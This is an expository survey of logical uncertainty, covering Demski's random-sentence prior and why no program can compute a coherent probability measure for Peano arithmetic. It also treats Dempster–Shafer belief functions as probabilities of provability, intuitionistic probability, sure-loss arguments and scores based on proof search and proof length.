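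### Drawing sentences at random

The weights in that mixture depend on an arbitrary numbering of sentences. Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) ties them to simplicity instead. Demski generates sentences at random from a grammar in which each possible next piece, such as "not", "and", a quantifier or a predicate, has a fixed probability. Predicates and variables are numbered, and in his example each digit has probability 1/11, as does ending the number, so every extra digit makes a symbol 11 times rarer. A long sentence requires many specific choices, so it generally comes up less often than a short one.

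The process begins with an empty collection and draws one sentence after another. It keeps each sentence that is consistent with the collection so far and discards the rest. The draws never end, but with probability 1 each sentence or its negation enters the collection after finitely many draws. The value of a sentence is the probability that it ever enters the collection.

Demski proves that this function is coherent. A provable sentence never conflicts with a consistent collection, so the process accepts it as soon as the grammar generates it, which is certain to happen eventually. If "S or R" has entered, the process cannot accept both not-S and not-R, so at least one of S and R must eventually enter. The value of "S or R" is therefore the chance that at least one of them enters, which is the sum of their values when the two are incompatible. The function is also non-dogmatic, because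 any consistent sentence might be the first one drawn.

If the collection starts empty, the only provable sentences are the truths of pure logic. To get a measure for PA, we can add the axioms of PA to the collection before the first draw, as Garrabrant and colleagues do in a variant of the method. They also draw random computer programs instead of random sentences. Each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences, and the process accepts or rejects the whole list.

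If a program of k bits prints only the sentence S, and T does not refute S, then S has a value of at least 2⁻ᵏ in this variant. So a very long sentence with a simple pattern can have a higher guaranteed minimum than a shorter one with no pattern. In Demski's grammar, a simple pattern does not raise the minimum this way, because every symbol in a sentence lowers the sentence's chance of appearing.

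*A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that the variant learns less well from observations than Solomonoff induction, a similar theoretical method of prediction that gives more weight to simpler programs. The author offers only a proof sketch and admits that it has a gap at the end.

Nobody can run either process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a collection is consistent. Demski therefore gives a sampling method for estimating the value of a sentence S. It builds random collections one after another. While building the t-th collection, it spends time t searching for a contradiction after each draw, and removes the new sentence if it finds one. Once the collection contains S or not-S, it records which and starts the next collection.

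The share of collections that contain S converges to the value of S. Any contradiction takes only a finite time to find, so collections with undetected contradictions become rare as t grows. (Anyone who implements the published pseudocode should clear the current sentence after rejecting it and before starting each new collection. As printed, the program can count S as accepted just after removing it, and from the second collection on it repeats the first result for ever.)

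The method is far too slow to use. If S has 20 symbols and the grammar picks the right symbol 1 time in 10, S comes up on average once in 10²⁰ draws. The time-limited version of the program-based variant in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* is even slower. At stage t, each search for contradictions can run for up to 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on steps, with t twos in the tower. At stage 5, that limit has 19,729 digits.

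### How much the builder decides

The theory with the single axiom "A implies B" is small enough to compare methods by hand. Put the axiom in the collection, draw repeatedly from A, not-A, B and not-B with equal probability, and keep each draw that is consistent with the collection. The first draw has four possible results:

- A, which together with the axiom forces B.
- not-A, which leaves B and not-B equally likely.
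- B, which leaves A and not-A equally likely.
- not-B, which together with the axiom forces not-A.

A therefore enters with probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, and B with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/4 = 5/8. Equal weights on the completions gave 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B.

The value of A also depends on when the axiom is added. If the collection starts empty, the same draws make all four combinations of A and B equally likely. Conditioning on "A implies B" afterwards rules out "A and not-B" and leaves the other three with 1/3 each. So learning the axiom by Bayes' rule gives A the value 1/3, while starting with it gives 3/8.

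Even a change of notation affects the result. Let C be an abbreviation for "A and B", and add C and not-C to the sentences in the draw. Given the axiom, C is equivalent to A, so the process now has two ways of accepting A and two ways of rejecting it. The value of A rises to 5/12 and that of B to 2/3, although the theory proves nothing new about either.

*Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* proposes a different rule. A Bayes score rewards an assignment for giving high values to the sentences that turn out to be true, and the rule picks the assignment with the best score under the worst-case completion. If only A and B count towards the score, and count equally, the rule gives each the value 1/2. This puts no weight on the completion that rejects A and accepts B, so getting a non-dogmatic function requires scoring more sentences. The rule's author prefers Demski's method.

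| How the builder sets the weights | A | B | A after learning B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on each completion | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Random draws, starting with the axiom | 3/8 | 5/8 | 3/5 |
| The same, with an abbreviation for "A and B" in the draw | 5/12 | 2/3 | 5/8 |
| Best worst-case score on A and B alone | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

All four methods must give "A implies B" the value 1 and "A and not-B" the value 0, so none can make A more probable than B. Within that limit, A and B can take any values from 0 to 1. The choice of values also affects later learning. As the last column shows, the same observation can leave A with a probability anywhere from 1/2 to 1.

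### Why no program can compute the values

A truth table quickly gives the values for the one-axiom theory. Mercier and colleagues prove that no program can compute any coherent function for PA, whatever the choice of weights.

If a program could compute such a function P, we could use it to construct a completion. We start with S₁ and its negation. Their values add up to 1, so at least one is above 0. No general method can show that a value is exactly 0, but calculating a positive value accurately enough will show that it is positive. So we calculate both values side by side, more and more accurately, until one is clearly above 0, and accept that sentence.

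We then do the same for S₂, using the values of "S₂ and the accepted sentence" and "not-S₂ and the accepted sentence". These add up to the value of the accepted sentence, which is positive, so at least one of them must be positive. We continue this way through the whole list.

At every step, the conjunction of the accepted sentences has a positive value. P gives 0 to everything that PA refutes, so PA does not refute this conjunction. The accepted sentences are therefore consistent with PA. They also decide every sentence, and a program can check whether any given sentence is among them. They would then form a complete and consistent theory containing PA, with axioms that a computer can check, which contradicts the first incompleteness theorem.

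The values of a coherent function for PA cannot all be computable from below either. The values of S and not-S add up to 1, so subtracting a lower bound for not-S from 1 gives an upper bound for S. If a program could produce lower bounds that rise to the value of every sentence, it could bound each value from both sides and calculate it to any accuracy. A coherent function for PA can therefore be at best computable in the limit.

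### An argument that does not use additivity

The proof above uses additivity at every step, but a shorter argument shows that dropping additivity is not enough to get a computable measure. Suppose a program computes some function that is above 0.9 on every theorem of PA and below 0.1 on every refutable sentence. The function need not be additive, and it may take any values on independent sentences.

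If we calculate each sentence's value to within 0.1 and collect the sentences whose results are above 0.5, the resulting set contains every theorem and no refutable sentence. A program can always determine whether a given sentence is in this set. Logicians say that such a set computably separates the theorems from the refutable sentences.

No such box exists for PA, and the proof is nearly the same as the proof that no program can decide which sentences are theorems. Since a program can check whether a sentence is in the box, Gödel's technique gives a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "G is outside the box". If G is in the box, PA refutes it, but the box contains no refutable sentences. If G is outside the box, PA proves it, but the box contains every theorem.

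By this argument, a candidate measure goes wrong on G, and anyone can settle whether G is outside the box by running the measure's own program on it. So every program that returns a value for each sentence is badly wrong about some sentence that PA can prove or refute by tracing the program's run. Such errors may be rare, and a measure could still do well on the sentences that people ask about.

Cheng (2022), in *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics*, states a stronger fact about PA. If one program lists at least all the theorems, another lists at least all the refutable sentences, and the two lists have no sentence in common, then an algorithm can use the programs' code to compute a sentence that neither will ever list. The same algorithm works for every such pair of programs.

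The limit therefore applies to belief functions and search-based scores as well as to probabilities, but it depends on a gap between the values for theorems and those for refutable sentences. Suppose a program lists the theorems of PA one by one, and a function gives a sentence the value ½ + 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ if it first appears as the n-th entry, ½ − 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ if its negation does, and ½ if neither ever appears. This function is computable, because checking the first n entries gives the value to within 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹. Every theorem is above ½ and every refutable sentence is below it, but a theorem that appears late in the list has a value so close to ½ that in practice nobody could tell it from an independent sentence.

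The proof through completions requires a theory with no computable completion. The separation argument has a stronger requirement, that no program can separate the theory's theorems from its refutable sentences, but many theories much weaker than PA meet it. *Pour-El's Landscape* (2023) traces the result for R, a very weak theory of arithmetic, to work by Raymond Smullyan in 1958.

*Essential Hereditary Undecidability* (2022) cites Andrzej Ehrenfeucht's example of a theory that has no computable completion, although a program can separate its theorems from its refutable sentences. For that theory, a program can compute a function that gives every theorem 1 and every refutable sentence 0, but not one that is also additive. For PA, no program can compute either kind of function.

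### Uncertainty about a digit of π

The main objection to coherent functions is that they are no use for most of the questions that make people want a measure. The sentence about the digit of π, for example, has the value 1 or 0 whichever completions the builder favours. Yuan describes the remaining uncertainty as being about which of the many models of PA is the "true" system of natural numbers. That is a real question, but someone betting on the digit does not need to answer it.

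The same is true of any program that stops, because a record of its run amounts to a proof of what it prints. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to know which of two programs will be faster on some data without running both. A coherent function represents what a reasoner would believe after thinking forever, by which time both programs would have finished.

One reply is that nobody can use the exact function, only an approximation produced by a finite amount of work, which is not logically omniscient. Demski makes this point about his sampling method. If the proof of a sentence is too long to find in the time allowed, the method treats the sentence just as it would an unprovable one, and its value depends on how well it fits the evidence and the logical connections found so far. He expects the value of a general statement to rise as more of its instances turn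 out to be true, but says this can't be made precise without further assumptions about the approximation.

He also admits that confirming more and more instances of a general statement does not raise its value to 1, even in the limit. That would require the Gaifman condition, under which every true sentence of arithmetic gets the value 1 and every false one gets 0.

At an early stage, the sampling method might give each of the ten sentences "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is d" a value close to 1/10. By symmetry, this should happen if the grammar produces all ten equally often and the search for contradictions is long enough to show that exactly one of them can hold but too short to find the digit. However, a typical grammar would produce the sentence for 0 much more often than the one for 7, because the basic language of PA has no symbol for 7 and expresses it as "the next number" applied seven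 times to 0. The early values would then favour small digits for reasons unrelated to π.

Convergence does not correct this. A program can give "the digit is 7" the value 0.99 until it finds a proof or a refutation, then change to 1 or 0, and still converge to exactly the same coherent function as a program that starts at 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues object to convergence as a standard because it allows arbitrary values until the calculation finishes, and by then nobody needs an estimate.

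Mercier and colleagues compare the situation with statistics, where many methods are also exactly right only in the limit. Statisticians can rely on those methods because they often know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows. No program can provide such a guarantee for a coherent function on PA. If a program could output a bound on its own error that shrank to zero, a user could get the value to any desired accuracy by waiting until the bound was small enough, which would make the function computable. Any case for trusting an approximation at a finite stage must therefore rest on something other than its limit.

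One natural requirement is that the values should match known frequencies. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, imagine a hard question from a class whose members have turned out true 25% of the time. A sensible quick estimate is about 0.25, even though each question will eventually get the value 1 or 0. Uniform coherence requires values at finite stages to respect certain logical patterns, but this does not by itself guarantee such estimates. *Inductive Coherence* proposes a condition of this kind and says there is no known reason to expect it to produce 10% for the digit of π.

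Another option is to give up coherence altogether. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) defines probabilities that can differ between logically equivalent sentences, so a theorem can have a lower value than an obvious truth. The construction still imposes some weaker constraints on related sentences.

Mercier and colleagues suggest a different compromise, in which a reasoner who has learned both A and "A implies B" must give B the value 1, but need not start out certain of every theorem. They propose spreading weight over "impossible worlds", which are sets of sentences that may contain contradictions nobody has noticed. They have not yet worked out how to define a computable function that learns this way.

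## Measuring the chance that a sentence can be proved

A reasoner who is unsure which premises to trust can give each set of premises a probability of being the right set to accept. The value of a sentence can then be the probability that the right set proves it. This value is not additive, because a set of premises may prove neither a sentence nor its negation.

### Support and possibility

The degree of support of a sentence S is the probability that the accepted premises, together with T, prove S. Its degree of possibility is the probability that they do not refute S, which equals 1 minus the support of not-S.

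Suppose T contains only the rules of logic, and a reasoner accepts premise A with probability 0.8 and, independently, accepts "A implies B" with probability 0.5.

| Accepted premises | Probability | What they prove about B |
|---|---|---|
| A and "A implies B" | 0.4 | B |
| A only | 0.4 | nothing |
| "A implies B" only | 0.1 | nothing |
| neither | 0.1 | nothing |

B has support 0.4 and not-B has support 0, which leaves 0.6 uncommitted. B has possibility 1, since no set of premises refutes it, and not-B has possibility 0.6. "B or not-B" has support 1 because every set proves it, although the supports of B and not-B add up to only 0.4.

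A weaker rule replaces additivity. Premises that prove S or prove R also prove "S or R", and they prove both S and R exactly when they prove "S and R". So the support of "S or R" is at least the support of S plus the support of R, minus the support of "S and R". It can be greater, because premises may prove "S or R" without proving either part.

The probability of accepting a premise also differs from the probability that it is true. If A were true with probability 0.8 and "A implies B" with probability 0.5, then by the ordinary rules of probability the negation of "A implies B", which is "A and not-B", would also have probability 0.5. That would leave "A and B" with probability 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, but its support in the example is 0.4.

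### How belief functions became probabilities of provability

The mathematics of support comes from a theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed in 1976. Their belief functions can put weight on a set of possibilities without dividing it among its members. In the example, accepting A alone puts 0.4 on the pair "A and B" and "A and not-B" without splitting it between them.

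Smets (2000) uses a murder case in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model* to show how belief functions differ from ordinary probability. A witness whose reliability is 0.7 testifies that the killer is male. If a man and a woman were equally likely beforehand, the usual calculation adds half of the remaining 0.3 and gets 0.85. Smets counts only the 0.7 that the testimony justifies, because an unreliable witness tells us nothing about the killer's sex.

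The link with proof came through modal logic, which adds an operator □ to ordinary logic. The operator can mean "it is known that" or "it is provable that". Ruspini (1986), in *The Logical Foundations Of Evidential Reasoning*, built probabilities on a logic of knowledge to separate the state of a system from what a rational agent knows about it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl took □ to mean provability. In an email to other researchers, *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions* (1999), he recalled struggling to understand the Dempster–Shafer theory in 1987–88 until he identified belief functions with the "probability of necessity", or of provability. He called this metaphor "a constant source of insight" in his *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*.

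Smets sets out the connection in one equation. For any sentence p, a consistent reasoner has proved p, has proved not-p, or has proved neither. These three cases exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to 1:

P(□p) + P(□not-p) + P(neither) = 1.

If we define the belief in p as P(□p), the beliefs in p and not-p can add up to less than 1. The underlying probabilities still obey the usual axioms, but they apply to sentences about what the reasoner has proved.

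Probabilistic argumentation starts from the premises, as in the example above. A set of uncertain assumptions that proves a hypothesis is an argument for it, and a set that proves its negation is an argument against it. The hypothesis's degree of support is the probability that at least one argument for it holds. Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues discuss the theory alongside the more common approaches, which put a probability function on the sentences of a logic or write probabilities into its syntax. Smets describes a closely related theory, the theory of hints. Its founders, Jürg Kohlas and Paul-André Monney, chose the word "support" over "belief" to avoid suggesting a personal opinion.

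In *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, Pearl also argues that the usual ways of encoding if-then rules as belief functions give counterintuitive results, for instance in reasoning by cases. Suppose we accept "A implies B" and "not-A implies B" independently, each with probability 0.9. The support for B is 0.81, because proving it takes both premises. But if B holds 90% of the time when A does and 90% of the time when A does not, its probability is 0.9. The lower figure is therefore wrong for rules of thumb that have exceptions, but it is the chance that a mathematical proof in two halves is sound if each half has an independent 10% chance of containing a fatal mistake.

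### Learning that a sentence is true, or that it has a proof

A belief function can change in two ways when the reasoner learns about B, and Smets (1993) derives both from the probability of provability. One is Dempster's rule of conditioning, which adds B to every set of premises when the reasoner learns that B is true. In the example with two premises, A keeps its support of 0.8 because B does not help to prove A.

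Suppose the reasoner learns instead that the accepted premises prove B. Only the first row of the table fits this, and the premises in that row include A, so the support of A rises to 1. This update is the geometric rule, which divides the support of "A and B" by the support of B.

Someone building a provability measure has to record whether a report established that a conjecture is true or that a proof of it exists from premises the reasoner already accepts. Dempster's rule applies in the first case and the geometric rule in the second, even if the proof is not yet public.

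### When premises conflict

We now add a third premise, not-B, which the reasoner accepts independently with probability 0.3. With probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12, the reasoner accepts all three premises, which together are contradictory and so prove every sentence. We can count this 0.12 as support for every sentence, set it aside, or exclude it and divide the other probabilities by 0.88 so that they add up to 1.

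| Treatment of the conflict | B | not-B | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as support for every sentence | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Set aside as a separate 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Excluded, with the rest renormalised | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

(The first row adds up to 1.12 because the conflict counts for both B and not-B.)

Renormalising assumes that the right set of premises is consistent and that we learn nothing from a contradiction except that we drew a wrong set. It also lowers the probability of accepting A from 0.8 to 0.77, that of accepting "A implies B" from 0.5 to 0.43, and that of accepting not-B from 0.3 to 0.20. Accepting one premise is no longer independent of accepting the others, since we can't accept all three together.

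The result can be misleading when the conflict is large. Suppose we have purported proofs of both S and not-S, and accept each independently with probability 0.99. They conflict with probability 0.98. After renormalising, S and not-S each have support of about 0.497, and only 0.005 is uncommitted. These numbers resemble those for a fair coin, although the evidence mainly shows that something has gone wrong.

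Smets prefers to keep the conflict as a separate amount, visible to the user. He says it may arise because the sources disagree or because the list of possibilities omits the true one. Shafer's original theory did not allow any weight on a contradiction.

### Approximating support from below

The main benefit of giving up additivity is that a program can approximate the values from below. Suppose a program lists sets of premises one by one and can calculate their weights, which add up to 1. At stage t, it runs a t-step search for a proof of S from each of the first t sets, then adds up the weights of the sets for which it has found one. The total never falls, and the search eventually reaches every proof, so the total converges to the support of S. Contradictory sets count as support for every sentence.

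The method also works when the reasoner accepts or rejects each of infinitely many premises independently. Each proof uses only finitely many premises, so the program can calculate the chance that the reasoner accepts every premise of at least one proof found so far. If the first proof of B uses A and "A implies B", the bound is 0.4. If a second proof uses only a new premise C, which the reasoner accepts with probability 0.3, the bound rises to 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58.

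No program can do this for a coherent function on PA, but one can for support, because the bounds for S and not-S can leave a gap. The bound for not-S gives only an upper limit on the possibility of S, and while the search runs, a user can't tell how much of the gap is permanent.

After renormalising, the program's estimates are no longer guaranteed lower bounds. If u is the unnormalised support of S and c is the probability of a contradiction, the renormalised support is (u − c)/(1 − c). The program approximates both u and c from below, but a newly found contradiction can lower the estimate. The estimates still converge if c is below 1.

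### From doubtful premises to arithmetic

The literature on belief functions is mostly about doubtful premises in logics where a program can always decide what follows from what. Smets uses a propositional language with finitely many basic sentences, so a truth table can settle every question of proof. He says extending the theory to infinite languages would be useless for his purpose. Applying the theory to arithmetic goes beyond this work and changes how some of the examples behave.

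The theory works well for Con(PA). Suppose a reasoner takes PA as certain and accepts the induction principle in Gentzen's proof with probability 0.95. Con(PA) then has support of at least 0.95. If no other premise bears on Con(PA), its negation has support 0 and the remaining 0.05 is uncommitted. A coherent function that gave Con(PA) the value 0.95 would have to give its negation 0.05, even if the reasoner had no argument against consistency.

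The sentence about the digit of π is harder to handle. Suppose someone claims that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is 7, and we accept the claim with probability 0.7. In a propositional language, the sentence gets support 0.7. But if PA is part of the background theory and the digit is in fact 7, the sentence has support 1 even without the claim. If the digit is something else, PA refutes the claim, so there is a 0.7 probability of a contradiction. Every sentence, including 0 = 1, then has unnormalised support of at least 0.7. Renormalising discards the claim and gives the sentence that the digit is 7 the value 0.

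No feasible search would find that contradiction. Once the program took the claim into account, its lower bound for "the digit is 7" would be 0.7, and would stay there for as long as anyone could run the program. This unfinished estimate is more useful than the value it converges to, but convergence gives no reason to trust it, as with coherent functions.

### Intuitionistic probability

The values of B and not-B can also add up to less than 1 if we keep additivity but switch to intuitionistic logic, which does not include the general law "A or not-A". On this view, we can assert a disjunction only if we have a way to establish one of its parts, so we cannot assert that an open conjecture is either true or false.

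Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, define a probability function for any logic by four conditions:

- A sentence that implies everything has the value 0.
- A sentence that everything implies has the value 1.
- If p implies q, the value of q is at least that of p.
- P(p) + P(q) = P(p or q) + P(p and q).

"Implies" here refers to implication in the chosen logic. In intuitionistic logic, "A and not-A" still has the value 0, so P(A) + P(not-A) = P(A or not-A), but this sum need not be 1.

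To construct such a function, Jehle and Weatherson put weights on stages of knowledge, each of which may lead to later stages. A basic sentence that is true at one stage stays true at all later ones. "A or B" is true at a stage only if A is true there or B is true there, and "not-A" is true at a stage only if A is not true at that stage or any later one. The value of a sentence is the total weight of the stages where it is true. If a starting stage from which B could still turn out either way has weight 0.6, and a later stage where B is true has weight 0.4, then B has the value 0.4 and not-B has 0, as in the example with two premises. But "B or not-B" has the value 0.4 here, whereas its support in that example was 1.

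They wanted to defend the view that someone who sees that p can be justified in believing p without first having reason to trust their eyes. Critics had pointed out that in classical probability, learning "it appears that p" can never raise the probability of "if it appears that p, then p". That conditional is true whenever it does not appear that p, so learning that it does appear that p only rules out cases where the conditional is true. In an intuitionistic model with three stages, the same evidence can raise the conditional's probability from any value above 0, however small, to 1.

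Jehle and Weatherson then consider someone who is unsure which logic is correct. If the person gives classical logic a probability of 0.95, and would give "A or not-A" the value 0 if intuitionistic logic were correct, the weighted average for that sentence is 0.95. For functions that give 0 only to impossible sentences, they prove that mixing a classical function with a properly intuitionistic one gives another intuitionistic function. So a reasoner with even slight doubt about classical logic no longer has classical probabilities.

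This kind of logical uncertainty is about which rules of reasoning are valid, so modelling it does not help someone who knows the rules but hasn't finished a calculation. Intuitionistic arithmetic also determines the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, so "the digit is 7" still has the value 1 or 0. Jehle and Weatherson restrict most of their results to propositional logic and note that adding "for all" and "there is" would complicate them.

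### The sure-loss objection

The traditional objection to non-additive values is that anyone who bets by them can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose a reasoner will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if a sentence is true, at a price equal to the sentence's support. In the example with two premises, an opponent buys a ticket on B for 40 cents and gets one on not-B for nothing. One of the tickets must pay $1, so the reasoner is certain to lose 60 cents.

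Smets replies that belief and betting are separate. A reasoner holds beliefs as a belief function and converts them into ordinary probabilities only to make a decision. The conversion, which he calls the pignistic transformation after a Latin word for a bet, divides each uncommitted weight equally among the possibilities it covers. Since the resulting prices are additive, this opponent can't force a loss. Smets's list of his own work, *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty*, includes a 1993 paper that extends the defence to successive bets made as information arrives.

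The prices now depend on how we list the possibilities. If the list contains only B and not-B, half of the uncommitted 0.6 goes to B, so B's price is 0.70. If we list the four combinations of A and B, B's price is about 0.72. Similarly, a reasoner with no evidence about the digit of π prices "the digit is 7" at 1/10 if the list contains all ten digits, but at 1/2 if it contains only "7" and "not 7".

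Smets accepts this dependence. In his example, a guard in a power plant knows nothing about two circuits, one with two possible states and one with three. The guard prices a bet on the first state at 1/2 for the two-state circuit and 1/3 for the three-state circuit, and keeps those prices after learning that these two states always occur together. An opponent who could trade at both prices at once would make a certain profit, so all bets offered together need a single list of possibilities. Arithmetic has infinitely many sentences and no natural list, so whoever builds the measure has to choose one.

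A more cautious reasoner can use two prices, buying a ticket on a sentence for no more than the sentence's support and selling it for no less than the sentence's possibility. If every set of premises is consistent, we can assign each set's weight to a completion that contains it. This gives a coherent probability function whose values all lie between support and possibility. Under this function, none of the reasoner's trades has an expected loss, so no finite combination of them can guarantee a loss.

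Ruspini, Lowrance and Strat (1992), in *Understanding Evidential Reasoning*, favour this reading of belief functions as intervals of possible probabilities, and argue that it needs nothing beyond classical probability theory. Smets rejects it, partly because the two approaches give different results after new evidence. The caution also rules out useful bets when everything is uncommitted, because the reasoner then buys only at 0 and sells only at 1.

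The objection also assumes that the number is a price for the truth of B. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (Kerkvliet and Meester, 2015) uses a belief function to describe someone's knowledge of the facts, not the facts themselves. In the matching bets, one ticket would pay if the accepted premises prove B, another if they prove not-B, and a third if they prove neither. Their prices in the example are 0.4, 0 and 0.6, which add up to 1, so an opponent has nothing to exploit.

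The betting argument does not depend on classical logic. In *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, Hosni and Landes (2023) credit Jeff Paris with showing that the requirement to avoid a sure loss makes sense for many logics and leads to different rules in each.

If a ticket pays only when PA proves the sentence on it, buying at additive prices loses money. If PA proves only truths, it proves neither Con(PA) nor its negation, so anyone who pays a total of $1 for tickets on both will never get any of the money back.

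## Scoring a sentence by proof search and proof length

Support and coherent probability both count a proof fully even if nobody has found it. Someone with a day to think, or a program with a fixed amount of memory, needs values that depend on the reasoning done so far or on how much reasoning remains.

### Coherence over the inferences already made

In "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967), Ian Hacking answered Savage by changing what counts as possible. The usual theory counts something as possible if it is logically consistent, while Hacking counts it as possible for a person if that person does not know it to be false. Someone can know A, and know that A implies B, without knowing B, because they have not drawn the inference. The axioms of probability then apply to what the person knows at the time, and drawing an inference counts as learning something new.

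Suppose nobody has tested a number N near 10¹⁰⁰, and someone gives it a probability of about 1/230 of being prime. Every prime above 2 is odd, but only half of all whole numbers are, so by Bayes' rule, finding that N is odd doubles the probability to about 1/115. Finding that 3 does not divide N multiplies it by 3/2, and finding the same for 5 multiplies it by 5/4, which brings it to about 1/61. If 7 then turns out to divide N, the probability falls to 0. A coherent function could make none of these changes, because PA already proves or refutes each claim about what divides N.

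An opponent who has already factored N can win money from this person, but only by knowing more, just as someone who has seen the end of a race can win a bet against someone who hasn't. On Hacking's approach, a sure loss shows a fault in the person's values only if the opponent uses only what the person also knows.

Haim Gaifman developed a related idea in "Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements" (2004). He starts from a finite set of sentences and requires probabilities to be coherent only with the logical connections that can be derived within that set. Two equivalent sentences may have different probabilities if the set contains no proof that they are equivalent.

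Suppose the stock contains the ten sentences "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 0", "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 1" and so on, and a statement that exactly one of them holds. A value of 1/10 for each is then coherent. If we could add every line of the calculation of that digit to the stock, the only coherent values would be 1 for the true sentence and 0 for the other nine.

Local coherence rules out some combinations of values but does not determine which of the rest to use. With the same stock, 0.91 for "the digit is 7" and 0.01 for each of the other nine is just as coherent as 1/10 for each. Checking even a small stock can take a lot of computation, since the truth table for 30 basic sentences has about a billion rows.

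In his 2014 MIRI report "Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics", Paul Christiano suggests a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences of first-order logic and revising them after observations. He regards relaxing logical consistency as the main technical difficulty. A bounded reasoner cannot meet all the usual consistency constraints, but if it drops too many, it can no longer make useful inferences or learn correctly from evidence.

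The report also treats a mathematical theory as a hidden structure that constrains physical observations. For example, the rules of multiplication constrain both what calculators display and how many tiles cover a floor. So when two calculators of different makes give the same product, their agreement is evidence about arithmetic, much as two thermometer readings are evidence about the temperature.

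### Giving higher values to shorter proofs

A 2014 proposal gives lower values to sentences that are harder to prove. If the shortest proof of a theorem has L lines, the theorem has the value ½ + 2⁻ᴸ. An axiom is a one-line proof of itself, so it has the value 1. A theorem whose shortest proof has two lines has the value 3/4, and one that needs three lines has the value 5/8. A refutable sentence gets 1 minus the value of its negation, and an independent sentence gets ½.

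Whenever the reasoner proves a sentence, it adds that sentence as a new axiom and recalculates all the values. A theorem with a ten-line proof starts at about 0.501. If the reasoner proves a lemma that leaves only three lines to go, the theorem's value rises to 5/8, and it reaches 1 when the proof is complete. The value therefore reflects how much of the proof remains.

Readers soon found problems with the proposal. Like any rule that gives every independent sentence ½, it is not additive, since the values of three mutually exclusive independent sentences add up to 3/2. It also makes some sentences less probable than sentences that imply them. If A is an axiom, it has the value 1, but "A or B" normally takes one more line to prove and so has the value 3/4.

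The rule for learning does not agree with Bayes' rule either. Suppose A, B and "A and B" are all independent of the theory, so each has the value ½. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B given A is ½ divided by ½, or 1, so a reasoner who accepts A should be certain of B. But if A becomes an axiom and B remains independent of the enlarged theory, the proposal leaves B at ½.

A more practical complaint is that calculating a theorem's value requires finding its shortest proof. By then, the reasoner knows the sentence is a theorem and may as well give it the value 1.

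The proposal's inventor expected the values to be uncomputable, but a program can compute them if we measure proof length in symbols instead of lines. A program can also compute the function based on a theorem's place in a list of theorems. With either function, a theorem's value can be too close to ½ to distinguish the theorem from an independent sentence. Even when we count lines, the value of a theorem whose shortest proof has 50 lines exceeds ½ by less than 10⁻¹⁵.

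### Weighing evidence by its length

*Logical thermodynamics*, a proposal from March 2014, keeps the additive rules and uses proof length to decide how strongly each proof affects the values. It starts with all "probability fields", which assign values to sentences so that propositional tautologies get 1 and p(A) = p(A and B) + p(A and not-B). A field must give 1 only to these tautologies, which a truth table can identify, so it need not give 1 to every theorem of arithmetic.

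The more a field p conflicts with the available evidence, the higher its energy E(p). A proof counts as evidence, and longer proofs contribute less to the energy. The final value of a sentence is its average value over all fields, with each field weighted by e^(−E(p)/T). In physics, the same formula gives the probability that a system at temperature T is in a state of energy E. T sets the amount of logical uncertainty. When T is high, fields that conflict with the evidence still count almost fully, and when T is close to 0, only the fields with the lowest energy matter.

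An earlier post by the same author, *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic*, uses penalties that grow with the square of the distance between a field's value and the value the evidence supports. If we apply such a penalty to a single sentence S with a single proof, the energy is (1 − p(S))², and the average value of S is about 0.94 at T = 0.01, about 0.58 at T = 1, and about 0.501 at T = 100. A longer proof has a smaller penalty, which has the same effect as raising T.

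In principle, this can give each of the ten sentences about the digit of π a value close to 1/10, as Demski's sampling method might. The temperature has to be low enough that the short proof that exactly one of them is true counts, but high enough that the enormous proof of which one is true doesn't. The average also has to treat the ten sentences alike.

A commenter objected that an agent should not have to assign a value that depends on a proof too long for it to write out. The author replied that when we calculate a value to limited precision, we should be able to ignore long evidence. A sentence whose shortest evidence is very long is "marginal", and if it has no simpler parts, its value is probably close to ½.

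*Logical thermodynamics* is only a sketch, as its author says. The average runs over infinitely many dimensions, and the author had not shown that the average is well defined, or that it gives a coherent function when the theory is consistent and T is 0. The author suggests first defining it for a finite set of sentences and then letting the set grow, but this approach has a problem if fields with equal energy have equal weight.

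Suppose we add ten basic sentences unrelated to S, along with all their logical combinations. The eleven basic sentences can be true or false in 2,048 ways, and a probability field divides a total weight of 1 among these ways. S is true in 1,024 of them, and nearly every way of dividing the weight puts close to half of it on those 1,024. At T = 0.01, the value of S falls from 0.94 to about 0.51, although the proof of S has not changed. Building on the proposal would require lowering T as the set grows, or weighting the fields differently.

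### An invented score for a search in progress

The next score is an invented illustration and does not come from the literature. It uses only the proofs that a search has found so far. We write each proof as a string of bits and let w(S) be the sum of 2^(−length) over the proofs of S found so far, so that a 10-bit proof adds 1/1,024. The score of S is

(e + w(S)) / (2e + w(S) + w(not-S)), where e = 2⁻¹².

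The small number e keeps the score at ½ until the search finds something.

| What the search has found | Score of S |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 |
| One 14-bit proof of S | 5/9, or about 0.56 |
| One 12-bit proof of S | 2/3 |
| One 10-bit proof of S | 5/6, or about 0.83 |
| One 10-bit proof of not-S | 1/6, or about 0.17 |

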